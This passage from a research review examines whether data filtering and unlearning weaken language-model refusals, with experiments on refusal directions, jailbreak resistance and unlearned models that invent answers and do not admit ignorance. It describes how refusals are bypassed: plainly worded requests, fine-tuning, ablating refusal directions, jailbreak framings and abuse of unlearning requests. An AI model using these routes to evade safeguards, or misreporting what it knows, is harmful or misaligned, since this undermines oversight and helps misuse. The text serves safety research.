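Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a filtered model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. For an unfiltered model, medical words are as familiar as any others, so it has to learn which text counts as medical.

This would explain why removal helped and loss masking didn't. A model trained with loss masking never learns to predict medical words, but they still appear in its input throughout pretraining, so they are less unfamiliar to it. The explanation doesn't account for the document-filtered model's first result, which was worse than those of both the removal model and the unfiltered model because the document-filtered model refused general questions. It was trained on more medical text than the removal model and less than the unfiltered one, so its results should have fallen between theirs.

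A separate test supports the idea that the removal model didn't understand medicine as a category any better than the others. Rathi and Radford trained probes on each model's activations to tell medical tokens from non-medical ones. The probes did slightly worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered model, and the gap closed as the models grew. All the models therefore held enough information to make the distinction. The removal model's advantage appeared only in refusal training, where the model had to learn the distinction from examples.

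Refusal that depends on unfamiliar words can fail on the many medical questions that contain none. When Rathi and Radford asked their chat models how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models took "cold" to mean low temperature. A question about a tight chest after climbing stairs would use only words that every model has seen thousands of times. A dangerous request in plain language could avoid refusal for the same reason.

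The cue could also disappear if someone fine-tunes a removal model on medical papers, because the model gains medical knowledge and the words become familiar. The same training might therefore weaken its refusals. Rathi and Radford tested medical fine-tuning and refusal training separately and didn't check whether a model trained to refuse still does so after medical fine-tuning. Larger models may have a similar problem even without an attacker, because they can learn more from the few passages that a filter misses.

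### Two questions from the same missing subject

Unfamiliarity can help a model recognize a whole subject, but it is little help in identifying which questions within the subject are dangerous. Rathi and Radford trained probes to tell papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. The probes did substantially worse on models whose training data had been filtered by token than on the unfiltered model, although they could still separate either field from non-medical text. On document-filtered models, they did about as well as on the unfiltered one. The models had only 61 million parameters, and the gap might shrink in larger models, as it did for the distinction between medical and non-medical text. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine control over several removed fields.

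Suppose a developer has removed organic chemistry from a model's training data. One user asks how to make 2-methyl-1,3,5-trinitrobenzene, and another asks how to make 2-methyl-1,3-butadiene. The first compound is TNT, and the second is isoprene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. A chemist can tell them apart, but both names are unfamiliar strings of tokens to the model. If it has learned to refuse whatever is unfamiliar, it will refuse both users. If the developer then trains it to answer questions about isoprene, it may start to answer questions about TNT as well. It could memorise these two names, but the same problem would arise with the next compound.

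When the model answers from memory, refusing both users does little harm, because it couldn't have given either of them a useful answer. Refusing both does more harm when users supply the chemistry themselves. Suppose the first user pastes in rough notes on making TNT and asks for clear instructions, while the second pastes in a safety data sheet for isoprene and asks for a summary. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can use facts in the prompt, so the model might well manage both tasks. Its missing knowledge would then no longer be a safeguard, and if it can't tell the two requests apart, it will either turn away the rubber chemist or help the bomb-maker. Rathi and Radford's refusal test used short questions with no supporting documents, so it didn't cover this case.

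### Refusing the unknown and refusing the harmful

Every question in HealthSearchQA is harmless. Someone who asks about botulism, for example, is probably worried about food safety. The removal model therefore learned to decline questions it couldn't answer, which may be quite different from learning to decline harmful ones.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared knowledge-based and safety-based refusals inside ordinary models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set had one prompt that no one could answer (usually because it referred to something invented), one that would be unsafe to answer, and a harmless, answerable version of each. For example, a request for a phone number might name a fictional person in the unanswerable prompt and a real private person in the unsafe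 one.

For each kind of refusal, they measured how the model's activations shifted between prompts it should refuse and matching prompts it should answer. The two shifts had fairly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar (1 would mean the same direction). Pushing activations along either direction generally made the models refuse more, though the effect varied a lot in size between model families. The two kinds of refusal therefore seem to rely partly on the same internal mechanisms.

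Recognising when to refuse carried over much better from unsafe prompts to unanswerable ones than the reverse. A probe trained to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones also separated unanswerable prompts from answerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on unanswerable prompts was about 95% accurate on that kind of prompt but only 58% to 63% accurate on unsafe ones, where guessing would give 50%.

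Son and colleagues didn't test filtered or unlearned models, and knowing nothing about an invented person is a much smaller gap than knowing nothing about a branch of science. Probe accuracy also isn't the same as behaviour. But their results suggest that training a model to say "I don't know" won't reliably teach it to recognise harm. A filtered model would still need refusal training on harmful requests, including requests in subjects it knows well.

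### Forgetting without admitting it

Without refusal training, a model that has lost its knowledge of a subject seldom declines questions about it. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this with several unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. They asked the models WMDP's biology questions without the answer options and counted how often the models declined or said they didn't know. After each refusal, they asked a follow-up question to see whether the model would stick to its refusal.

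| Model | Declined at first | Declined both times |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.85% | 1.53% |
| After RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% |
| After RMU and "I don't know" training | 63.41% | 26.17% |
| After RMU and ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% |

RMU made the model no more likely to say it didn't know an answer, and the RMU model often invented answers. Training it to say "I don't know" raised the refusal rate to 63%, but after one mild follow-up the model maintained only about four in ten of those refusals. ReVa, the method that Gu and colleagues propose, repeats RMU's forget step but pushes activations on hazardous text towards a direction taken from 20 prompts that the RMU model had declined, instead of towards a random vector. With ReVa, the model maintained about three-quarters of its refusals after the follow-up.

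These figures show that refusal training can work on a subject a model has lost, at least in part. They also point to a gap in Rathi and Radford's test, which counted a refusal as a success after a single reply. The removal model's refusals might fail just as easily after a follow-up question, or they might hold up better because the model has no hidden knowledge to draw on.

Gu and colleagues also found that a model can appear to admit ignorance by accident. When they added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions, models treated with gradient ascent or NPO chose it very often. The models chose the fifth option about as often when it read "I like the weather in California", because they had learned to avoid the first four letters. When the researchers shuffled the options, the NPO model picked "I don't know" 19% of the time and the remark about the weather 18% of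 the time, both close to the 20% expected from guessing.

### Is a harmless answer a refusal?

The reverse mistake is to credit refusal training when a model merely lacks the knowledge to do harm. *SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the two with a benchmark of 3,000 harmful requests in biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. The hazards are taken from laws and official standards and often appear under technical names, so TNT may appear as a formula. A language model wrote most of the requests, with instructions to make them look innocent to a layperson and harmful to an expert.

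Expertise should help a model most with these disguised requests, but knowledgeable models still failed on many of them. Among models from 2025, GPT-5's replies violated the benchmark's safety policy 20.4% of the time, GPT-4.1's 50.3%, and DeepSeek-R1's 84.9%. BioMistral-7B, a model with extra training on biomedical text, violated the policy on 90.2% of the biology requests. Jiang and colleagues suspect that specialist training weakened earlier safeguards in some models and that others had too little safety training to begin with. Knowing a subject may help a model recognise a disguised request, but it isn't enough to make the model refuse.

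To find out why the remaining replies were harmless, Jiang and colleagues ran a small follow-up on five models. They asked each model, yes or no, whether it had the knowledge to answer harmless questions involving the scientific terms in each harmful request. They attributed a harmless reply to safety training if the model answered yes, and to ignorance if it answered no. They attributed the vast majority of the harmless replies to safety training.

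This method relies on models' reports of their own knowledge. That may be reasonable for a large commercial model, although a model can recognise the name of a chemical without knowing how to misuse it. It would work badly for an unlearned model. The RMU models in Gu and colleagues' experiments almost never said that they didn't know something, so they might well answer yes, and a researcher would mistake their ignorance for an effect of safety training. A quiz on harmless facts about the same terms would be more reliable. Gu and colleagues did something similar when they compared refusal rates with multiple-choice scores. One model trained to say "I don't know" refused many questions but still scored well on the multiple-choice version, which showed that it had kept the knowledge.

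Jiang and colleagues also ran their benchmark on two models before and after RMU. The table gives the share of replies that broke the safety policy.

| Model | Biology, before → after RMU | Chemistry | All six subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 93.0% → 87.0% | 75.0% → 77.8% | 90.3% → 89.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 79.2% → 57.2% | 67.0% → 65.8% | 80.6% → 77.5% |

The improvement came almost entirely from biology. It was small for Zephyr, even though RMU had lowered its WMDP biology score to near chance. Zephyr had apparently lost much of the tested knowledge but kept trying to help.

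The scoring may be part of the explanation. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the replies. They instructed it to count any direct compliance as a violation, even if the answer was only partly correct, but also to reserve that label for content that would really help someone do harm. A confident but useless recipe could therefore be labelled a violation or safe. The judge also had to label every safe reply as one of two kinds of refusal, with no category for nonsense. Mixtral's 22-point drop in biology could therefore come from more refusals, more garbled answers or both. A yes-or-no test on the RMU models might have helped to separate these causes, but Jiang and colleagues report none.

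### Propensities and precise knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a model needs to understand harmful propensities but not precise technical facts. This would explain why filtering seems to protect against dangerous biology but not against toxicity. They count toxicity, attempted compliance with harmful requests, and adherence to a set of principles as propensities because a model can show them without precise knowledge. Scientific and engineering facts, by contrast, come from only a small part of the training documents.

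The evidence on toxicity loosely fits the first half, because models that saw less harmful text were sometimes harder to keep safe, though the effects were often small. Rathi and Radford's removal model lost its medical knowledge but still learned to refuse medical questions, which fits the second half.

Refusal, however, involves both propensities and knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues list attempted compliance as a propensity, which would include trying to help a user make a pathogen. Whether the model succeeds depends on its knowledge. Zephyr's results after RMU suggest that removing virology affects a model's ability to help much more directly than its willingness to try. A model might therefore need a general understanding of harm to refuse such requests reliably, even if it doesn't need the virology.

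Another difference between the two bodies of evidence, unrelated to propensities or knowledge, is when the models were tested. The differences between Maini and colleagues' models appeared only after further fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford tested their models straight after refusal training and didn't train them further. Their removal model might have lost its refusals after further fine-tuning too.

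The studies also differ in the type of filter. Those that found drawbacks in filtering harmful text mostly included or left out whole documents or pages, and when Rathi and Radford filtered medicine by document, refusal training went badly in their main experiment as well. Their good result came only from removing individual tokens. The type of filter may therefore matter more than the type of content. A fairer comparison would remove toxic text and a technical subject with the same kinds of filter, then measure refusals before and after further training. It should also test harmful and harmless requests about the missing subject, with the relevant facts in the prompt, because the model would then have to recognise harm without much knowledge of its own.

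## Does refusal survive when knowledge is unlearned?

Unlearning can damage refusals that a model has already learned, because developers may apply it to a finished assistant. It changes weights that the model also uses for other things, and the basic methods don't confine the change to knowledge. Data filtering can't cause this damage because it comes before refusal training.

A single layer shows how the change spreads. The layer multiplies an incoming vector x by a matrix of weights W. For one token of hazardous text, an unlearning step adds the product of two vectors, a and b, to that matrix:

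$$(W+ab^\top)x = Wx+(b\cdot x)\,a$$

Here b comes from the hazardous token, and a is the shift that makes the model predict the text worse. Any input that overlaps with b gets some of the same shift. A request for help growing anthrax probably gets a larger shift than a request for a cake recipe, because it overlaps more with a microbiology paper. If a happens to point away from refusal, the model becomes less likely to refuse. A retain set counteracts this only for inputs that resemble its examples.

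### Refusal as a direction

*Beyond Forgetting* builds on a 2024 result from Arditi and colleagues, who reported that a single direction in a model's activations mediates refusal. Researchers can look for such a direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding the direction to the model's activations makes it refuse more, and removing the direction makes it refuse less.

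Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search for cones in which every direction does so. A cone contains every combination of a few basic directions in which no weight is negative. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. To check a cone, they drew 256 directions from it, removed them one at a time, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

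*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the directions for 11 sets of refusals. The directions for safety and content-policy refusals were more like each other than like those for refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Steering along any of the directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing needlessly. Removing one direction left other refusal components in place. The paper attributes these results to a core of features shared by all refusals, plus others that mainly shape the style of each kind.

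Having several refusal directions therefore gives an unlearning update more chances to disrupt one by accident, but it may also let the model keep refusing when one is lost. These studies don't show which effect is larger.

A direction found by comparing harmful and harmless requests can also mix the model's recognition that a request is harmful with its tendency to decline. Damage to either would lower the refusal rate, so the rate alone can't be used to determine which one unlearning has damaged. If unlearning damages recognition, the model will treat a dangerous request like any other, and an activation probe for harmful requests may also fail. The probe may still work if unlearning damages only the tendency to decline, even though the model will comply.

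### What happens when directions overlap

In a two-dimensional example, how much of the refusal signal survives depends on its angle to the direction that unlearning removes. Suppose the refusal signal is the vector (1, 0), and unlearning removes everything along v = (0.5, 0.87), which is at 60 degrees to it. Their overlap is 0.5, so unlearning subtracts half of v from the signal. This leaves (0.75, −0.43), which has 87% of the signal's original length.

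At 30 degrees, v is (0.87, 0.5) and the overlap is 0.87. Subtracting 0.87 times v leaves (0.25, −0.43), which has length 0.5, so half of the signal remains. In general, the remaining length is the sine of the angle, so at 90 degrees the whole signal remains.

The loss may be worse than these lengths suggest, because the remaining signal points in a new direction. If later layers respond only to the part along the original refusal direction, they receive 75% of the signal in the first case and 25% in the second. The effect on behaviour also depends on the signal's original strength, so after a 25% loss the model might still refuse a blatant request but not a borderline one.

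A direction picked at random is very unlikely to overlap much with refusal. *Beyond Forgetting* includes a proof that, in d dimensions, the overlap between a random unit vector **u** and a fixed direction v is at most ε with probability at least

$$1-2\exp\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions. For ε = 0.05, the formula gives a probability of at least 98.8%. An overlap of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of about 87 degrees, and removing a direction at that angle would leave 99.9% of the refusal signal.

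Gradient ascent follows directions determined by the forget set, though, not random ones, and text about pathogens probably shares features with harmful requests about pathogens. RMU does use a random vector, but it replaces activations with that vector instead of removing the vector from them. Since a random vector contains almost no refusal signal, an RMU model whose activations fully matched it on hazardous text would lose its refusal signal there along with the knowledge. That would fit Gu and colleagues' finding that RMU models seldom declined biology questions, although those models rarely declined them before RMU either.

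### Why the size of the edit matters

Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, makes an argument about how far unlearning moves the weights. Let $L_S$ be the safety loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the replies that refusal training taught it. An unlearning step moves the weights θ a distance α in direction d. If d has length 1, the change in the safety loss is approximately

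$$L_S(\theta+\alpha d)-L_S(\theta)\approx \alpha\,\nabla L_S(\theta)\cdot d+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,d^\top\nabla^2L_S(\theta)\,d$$

The first term on the right is the slope of the loss in direction d, multiplied by the step. The second depends on the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes. Refusal training lowers the safety loss by following its slope downhill, so by the end the slope should be close to zero. That leaves the second term, which grows with the square of the step.

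Suppose the slope is zero and the curvature is 4. A step of 0.1 adds ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02 to the loss, and a step of 1 adds ½ × 4 × 1² = 2, so a step ten times as long adds a hundred times as much. Taking many small steps in the same direction doesn't avoid this, because ten steps of 0.1 end at the same place as one step of 1.

The argument suggests that gradient ascent, which can move the weights a long way, should damage refusal more than NPO, whose push fades.

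The argument also requires positive curvature in the direction that unlearning takes. If the loss is flat in that direction, unlearning doesn't raise it. The formula is an approximation that holds near the starting point, so Sweeney uses it to predict that gradient ascent will damage refusal, but not to predict how much. The slope is close to zero only for the data used in refusal training. For a disguised request unlike that data, the slope may be larger, and then even a small step could weaken the refusal.

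### An experiment with secret codes

Sweeney tested several unlearning methods on small models that had memorised invented secrets. Each model was fine-tuned in three stages, first on a harmless skill, then on 64 random codes that each belonged to a named project, and finally on refusing requests about those projects. Unlearning was meant to remove the codes and keep the refusals. For comparison, another copy of the model received the same skill and refusal training but was never trained on the codes.

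Sweeney measured forgetting by checking whether a model still ranked the true code above 31 decoys. A score of 0.5 means the ranking reveals nothing about the code, and 1 means the code always ranks first or always ranks last, since either pattern identifies it.

To measure refusal, Sweeney took the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a refusal and subtracted the logarithm of the probability that it assigns to a compliant reply. A larger margin, m, means a firmer refusal. "Refusal closure" compares the margin after unlearning with two reference points:

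$$\text{closure}=\frac{m_{\text{unlearned}}-m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{never learned}}-m_{\text{before}}}$$

A closure of 0 means that unlearning left the margin unchanged, and 1 means that the model refuses as firmly as the copy that never learned the codes. A negative closure means that unlearning weakened the refusals. For example, if the margin is 10 before unlearning, −20 after it, and 12 for the copy that never learned the codes, the closure is (−20 − 10) / (12 − 10) = −15.

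The scale is based on the assumption that the copy without the codes refuses more firmly than the copy with them. That assumption is consistent with Rathi and Radford's finding that a model can learn to refuse without knowing the subject. The difference would be unsurprising here, because the copy with the codes had practised giving them out.

| Method | Model | Runs | Refusal closure |
|---|---|---|---|
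| Gradient ascent | Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 6 settings | −15 to −33 |
| Gradient ascent | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 6 settings | −33 to −55 |
| Gradient ascent | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 5 trials, default setting | −43.4 on average |
| Gradient ascent | Qwen3.5-9B | 1 trial | −38.7 |
| NPO | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 5 trials | −1.33 on average |
| RMU | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 5 trials | about 0 |

Gradient ascent made the codes harder to extract but badly weakened the refusals. The refusals weakened even though the retain set included general refusal prompts, and even when that part of the loss had four times its default weight. When the secrets were realistic-looking profiles instead of random codes, the average closure was −146.8.

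Refusal didn't change after RMU, but the model could still pick out the secret codes, so this isn't evidence that refusal survives when RMU succeeds. Sweeney tried only one RMU configuration, which changed weights in the base model but not in the LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights added to the model) where the codes had been learned. A better-tuned version might have removed the codes and done more damage.

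The order of the methods is more informative than the sizes of the numbers. Closure is a ratio, so it can be very large when the two reference models differ only slightly. It also doesn't show whether a model has started to comply. If the margin in the earlier example had started at 100, with the same gap of 2, a closure of −15 would leave it at 70, still strongly in favour of refusal. The margins also compare fixed replies, which may not match what the models would write on their own.

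### Undoing what later training changed

Sweeney's proposed repair starts from a simple way to remove the codes: subtracting the weight changes made when the model learned them. But later refusal training altered the effect of those changes.

Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 10. Learning the codes raises it to 12, and refusal training then takes it to 21. Sweeney's method reverses the effect of the codes, so the weight starts at 8, and repeats the same refusal training. If this ends at 15, the two results differ by 6. Half of that is 3, so refusal training has turned the original change of 2 into a change of 3. The method therefore subtracts 3 from 21 to get 18, rather than subtracting 2 to get 19. If refusal training acts proportionally, 18 is the weight a model that never learned the codes would have reached.

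In a real model, the method estimates this altered change for all the trainable weights at once. It splits the estimate into the original change and the part that refusal training added, then tries 24 combinations of amounts to subtract from the weights. It keeps only the combinations that hide the codes, preserve the harmless skill and favour refusal on at least 99% of the validation prompts, then chooses the one with the firmest refusals.

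The repair gave a higher closure than simple subtraction in all 60 trials on the three smallest models, by 0.33 to 0.44 on average, and hid the codes about equally well. Its closure was also higher in all 11 trials on the 9-billion-parameter model and in all 70 further trials with new random seeds, ten of which used an 8-billion-parameter model.

A developer could use this method to remove private facts that a model learned in a separate stage. The method requires the weights from before and after that stage, and an exact repeat of the refusal training. Knowledge of dangerous biology is harder to remove this way, because models pick it up gradually during pretraining and there is normally no version of the weights from just before they learned it.

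The study has one author, and most of its models have between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Its secrets also differ from hazardous knowledge in ways that could bias the results in either direction. A random code isn't connected to anything else the model knows, so it should be easier to remove cleanly than virology. But the refusals concerned the same projects whose codes were being removed, so they may have been unusually vulnerable to the unlearning.

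Sweeney also didn't measure the curvature in the direction of gradient ascent, which the explanation depends on. In a check of eight trials, the curvature along directions used by the repair was positive throughout in only three.

### Babble where a refusal should be

Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) also test gradient ascent in *Dialectics of Alignment*. Their own method, SafeMoE, keeps harmful knowledge and is meant to control how the model uses it. They train small add-on modules on harmful replies, one for each category of harm, then use 800 safe, informative replies to train a router that picks two modules at each layer for every token. With 18 modules, the share of Mistral-7B's replies that GPT-4o judged safe rose from 17.4% to 90.8%. The harmful knowledge remains in the modules, so someone with access to the weights could bypass the router and use it.

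Hashemzadeh and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Mistral-7B with a forget set of 9,000 unsafe examples, and used a penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour on 5,800 other examples. The unlearned model stayed coherent on harmless prompts but broke down on unsafe topics, where it would, for example, print an empty "Answer" heading over and over.

They conclude that destructive unlearning "shatters the local latent space", meaning the model's internal representation of those topics. But they only describe the output and report no refusal rates or activation measurements. The original Mistral-7B also had no safety guardrails, so the comparison can't show whether gradient ascent would have preserved them.

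It does show that gradient ascent may leave nothing useful in place of the knowledge. Neither repeated headings nor a refusal helps anyone make a weapon, but a refusal can also direct a worried person to help. A test that counts only harmful replies would give both the same score.

### Changing RMU's target

RMU's random vector is only one possible target. *Beyond Forgetting* describes what happens when researchers use meaningful directions instead. They tried two methods, both with hazardous biology and cybersecurity text as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. If h is the original activation on hazardous text, v is the chosen direction and c is a positive constant, the two methods train the model to produce these new activations:

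$$\text{addition: } h+c\,v \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } h-c\,(h\cdot v)\,v$$

Addition pushes the activation along v, while ablation removes the activation's component along v. For refusal, the researchers took v from a probe trained to separate harmful from harmless instructions. They tested addition on harmless instructions from Alpaca and ablation on harmful ones from AdvBench, and counted refusals by keyword.

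| Model | Method and direction | Instructions | Refusals, before → after | WMDP, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Addition, random | Harmless | 8.6% → 9.6% | 54.4% → 26.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | Addition, refusal | Harmless | 8.6% → 37.5% | 54.4% → 26.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Addition, random | Harmless | 3.8% → 4.8% | 58.7% → 34.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Addition, refusal | Harmless | 3.8% → 100.0% | 58.7% → 31.8% |
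| Zephyr-7B | Ablation, random | Harmful | 90.3% → 82.7% | 54.4% → 52.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | Ablation, refusal | Harmful | 90.3% → 49.0% | 54.4% → 36.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ablation, random | Harmful | 98.1% → 98.1% | 58.7% → 57.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ablation, refusal | Harmful | 98.1% → 1.9% | 58.7% → 38.4% |

With the refusal direction, Llama refused either every harmless instruction or almost no harmful ones. The unlearning had targeted activations only on biology and cybersecurity text, so its effects spread well beyond the forget set, despite the Wikipedia retain set.

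The results for random directions don't show whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests after a random direction has suppressed its knowledge, which is the case that matters most for RMU. Adding a random direction greatly lowered WMDP scores and barely changed refusal, but the refusal test used only harmless instructions. Ablating a random direction barely changed Llama's refusals of harmful requests, but it also removed almost no knowledge. Addition also differs from RMU because it adds to the original activation, while RMU aims to replace it.

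The keyword counts may also overstate refusal. By this measure, Zephyr refused 90.3% of AdvBench's requests before unlearning, yet about 90% of its replies in Jiang and colleagues' tests broke the safety policy. The two sets of requests are very different, but some of Zephyr's apparent refusals may have contained a refusal phrase followed by an answer.

Refusal was one of several behaviours that changed with the choice of direction. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Zephyr's score on questions with one correct answer rose from 39.0% to 44.9% when the researchers added a direction for truthfulness, and fell to 26.1% when they ablated it. Adding a direction for positive sentiment cut the share of negative sentences that Zephyr labelled correctly from 82.5% to 43.9%. Another direction, taken from prompts that asked for capital cities, raised its score from 24.6%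 to 69.0% on a test of naming capitals without instructions.

Random directions sometimes had large side effects too. After addition with a random direction, Mistral-7B gave unusable answers for 93.2% of positive sentences, up from none, but for only 0.5% of negative sentences. The two results probably come from different runs, because their MMLU scores also differ. If so, a developer who finds one unlearned model harmless can't assume that another run of the same method will be harmless too.

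Gu and colleagues' ReVa, a variant of RMU, deliberately uses this kind of side effect to make a model decline questions about a forgotten subject. A developer who does this should also test ordinary requests, given Llama's refusal of every harmless instruction. *Refusal Is Not an Option* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) showed that people can also abuse unlearning requests to weaken a model's refusals.

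### Refusal tests on models unlearned for WMDP

There appear to be few direct tests of refusal before and after WMDP unlearning. The clearest is in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025), which examined two published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Tamirisa and colleagues had treated with Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR).

TAR first pushes activations on hazardous text towards random vectors, much as RMU does. It then trains the model further to make the unlearning harder to reverse by fine-tuning. The retain set for version 1 contained a lot of biology text by mistake, and version 2 corrected this.

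Qi and colleagues tested the models on SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, two sets of harmful requests that cover far more than biology. They also measured general knowledge, school maths, programming (HumanEval) and difficult reasoning tasks (BBH).

| Test | Original | TAR version 1 | TAR version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests, SORRY-Bench | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Complied with harmful requests, HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |
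| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| BBH | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |

On HEx-PHI, compliance rose about sevenfold for version 1 and more than fourfold for version 2. The table shows results for the more favourable of two prompt formats, which differ only in whether the prompt begins with a start-of-text marker. In the less favourable format, version 2 complied with 39.2% of SORRY-Bench requests and 21.8% of HEx-PHI requests.

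Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their refusal training during the extra training, as can happen with ordinary fine-tuning. The other scores fit that explanation, since the models also lost nearly all their ability at school maths, which has little to do with biological weapons. The loss of refusal may therefore have had no special connection to the loss of biology knowledge.

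Comparing the two versions also shows that the damage to refusal didn't simply depend on how much the model had forgotten. Version 1 lost more of its refusals than Version 2, yet it kept more of the knowledge. Both scored near chance on WMDP's biology questions under the standard procedure, but when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's normal chat format and took the answers from its full replies, Version 1 scored above 45% while Version 2 stayed near chance.

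Most of this isn't apparent from WMDP and MMLU scores alone. A ten-point drop on MMLU doesn't suggest that a model can no longer do school maths, and neither test measures refusal. Qi and colleagues also had GPT-4o generate 100 basic biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked by hand that they were harmless. Version 2 often answered them with nonsense. To measure this, they used GPT-2, an older language model, to score how improbable each reply was. The average score was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for version 1 and 16.4 for version 2, where higher scores indicate less fluent text.

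This gap in testing may be common. Barez and colleagues list five things to assess in an unlearning method: whether forgetting carries over to rephrased questions, whether harmless abilities survive, how many resources the method needs, whether it resists attacks, and whether it resists relearning. Elsewhere in the paper they call preserving safety features a challenge, but the list doesn't include refusal, so a model that had started helping with fraud could do well on all five.

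Jiang and colleagues' tests of RMU add little evidence on whether refusal survives unlearning, because their two models already complied with most harmful requests beforehand.

The Llama model did refuse most harmful requests before TAR, which makes it a better test case, but TAR involves more than unlearning. The damage might come from the activation training, the later training against tampering, or both. Testing the model after each stage would help separate their effects. Training another copy for just as long on harmless text would show how much refusal it loses without any unlearning.

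## Does unlearning in one area change refusal in others?

TAR targeted knowledge of a few hazardous subjects, but the two Llama models trained with it also refused less often on many other subjects. In another experiment, however, models that unlearned the answers to 100 harmful questions became much harder to trick into answering 317 others.

### Forgetting harmful answers

Refusal training teaches a model to recognise harmful requests, so attackers disguise them. A jailbreak is a prompt that does this, for example by presenting the request as dialogue for a villain in a play. In *Safe Unlearning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), who are not the team behind NPO, start from the observation that jailbreaks vary much more than the answers they produce. However someone asks for bomb instructions, the instructions come out much the same. They therefore train the model to make harmful answers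 unlikely, using this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{harm}}\mid q)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}}\mid q)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{help}}\mid b)\right]$$

Here q is a harmful question, b is a harmless one, and α and λ are weights. The first term is NPO's loss without its constant factor, applied to harmful answers. It makes those answers less likely but doesn't determine what the model should write instead, so the second term trains the model to refuse. The third term trains it to keep giving helpful answers to harmless questions.

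When Zhang and colleagues left out the refusal term, their models answered harmful questions with strings such as "useruseruser". When they left out the term for helpful answers, Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.23 instead of 6.78 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation. Its MMLU score was only about one point lower, so testing with MMLU alone would have missed most of the damage.

In their first experiments, they trained models on 100 harmful questions, each with one refusal and five harmful answers, and 500 harmless questions. None of the training questions contained a jailbreak. For testing, they combined 20 jailbreak prompts with 317 new harmful questions from two collections, GPTFuzzer and WildAttack, and used a classifier to find unsafe replies. They also counted how often the models refused questions from XSTest that sound dangerous but are harmless.

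| Model | Training | Unsafe replies to jailbreaks, GPTFuzzer | Unsafe replies to jailbreaks, WildAttack | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | None | 82.6% | 84.0% | 8.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | Refusals and helpful answers | 68.6% | 68.6% | 30.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | The same, with unlearning | 4.4% | 5.2% | 24.0% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 79.8% | 78.3% | 3.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusals and helpful answers | 38.5% | 34.6% | 26.4% |
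| Mistral-7B | The same, with unlearning | 6.9% | 5.7% | 19.6% |

Refusal training without unlearning almost eliminated unsafe replies to the new questions when they were asked plainly, but many jailbreaks still worked. Adding the unlearning term stopped most of these jailbreaks. It also led to fewer needless refusals than refusal training alone, although the models still refused at least three times as many harmless questions as they had originally. With only 20 harmful questions in training, the jailbreak success rate on Vicuna fell from 82.6% to 7.7%.

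These averages understate what a persistent attacker could do, because the attacker needs only one success. For 41% of the WildAttack questions on Vicuna and 60% on Mistral, at least one wording produced a reply that the classifier marked as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues note that many such replies agreed to help but gave no specific instructions.

### Why the protection spreads

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by comparing activations for questions and answers. Adding a jailbreak to a question moved its activations far from those of the plain version, which would explain why refusal training on plain questions carried over poorly. Harmful answers about different crimes clustered together, apart from harmless answers. Unlearning some of them would then make the others less likely too. The evidence for the clusters comes from two-dimensional plots, which can make groups look more distinct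 than they are.

Harmful answers also share steps and phrases. For instance, the training answers mentioned using a false ID, and after unlearning, the model became unlikely to include this step in an answer about smuggling a bomb through an airport. It also became unlikely to mention using a small bomb, which wasn't in the training answers. In an answer about hiring a hitman, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to about 0.00004.

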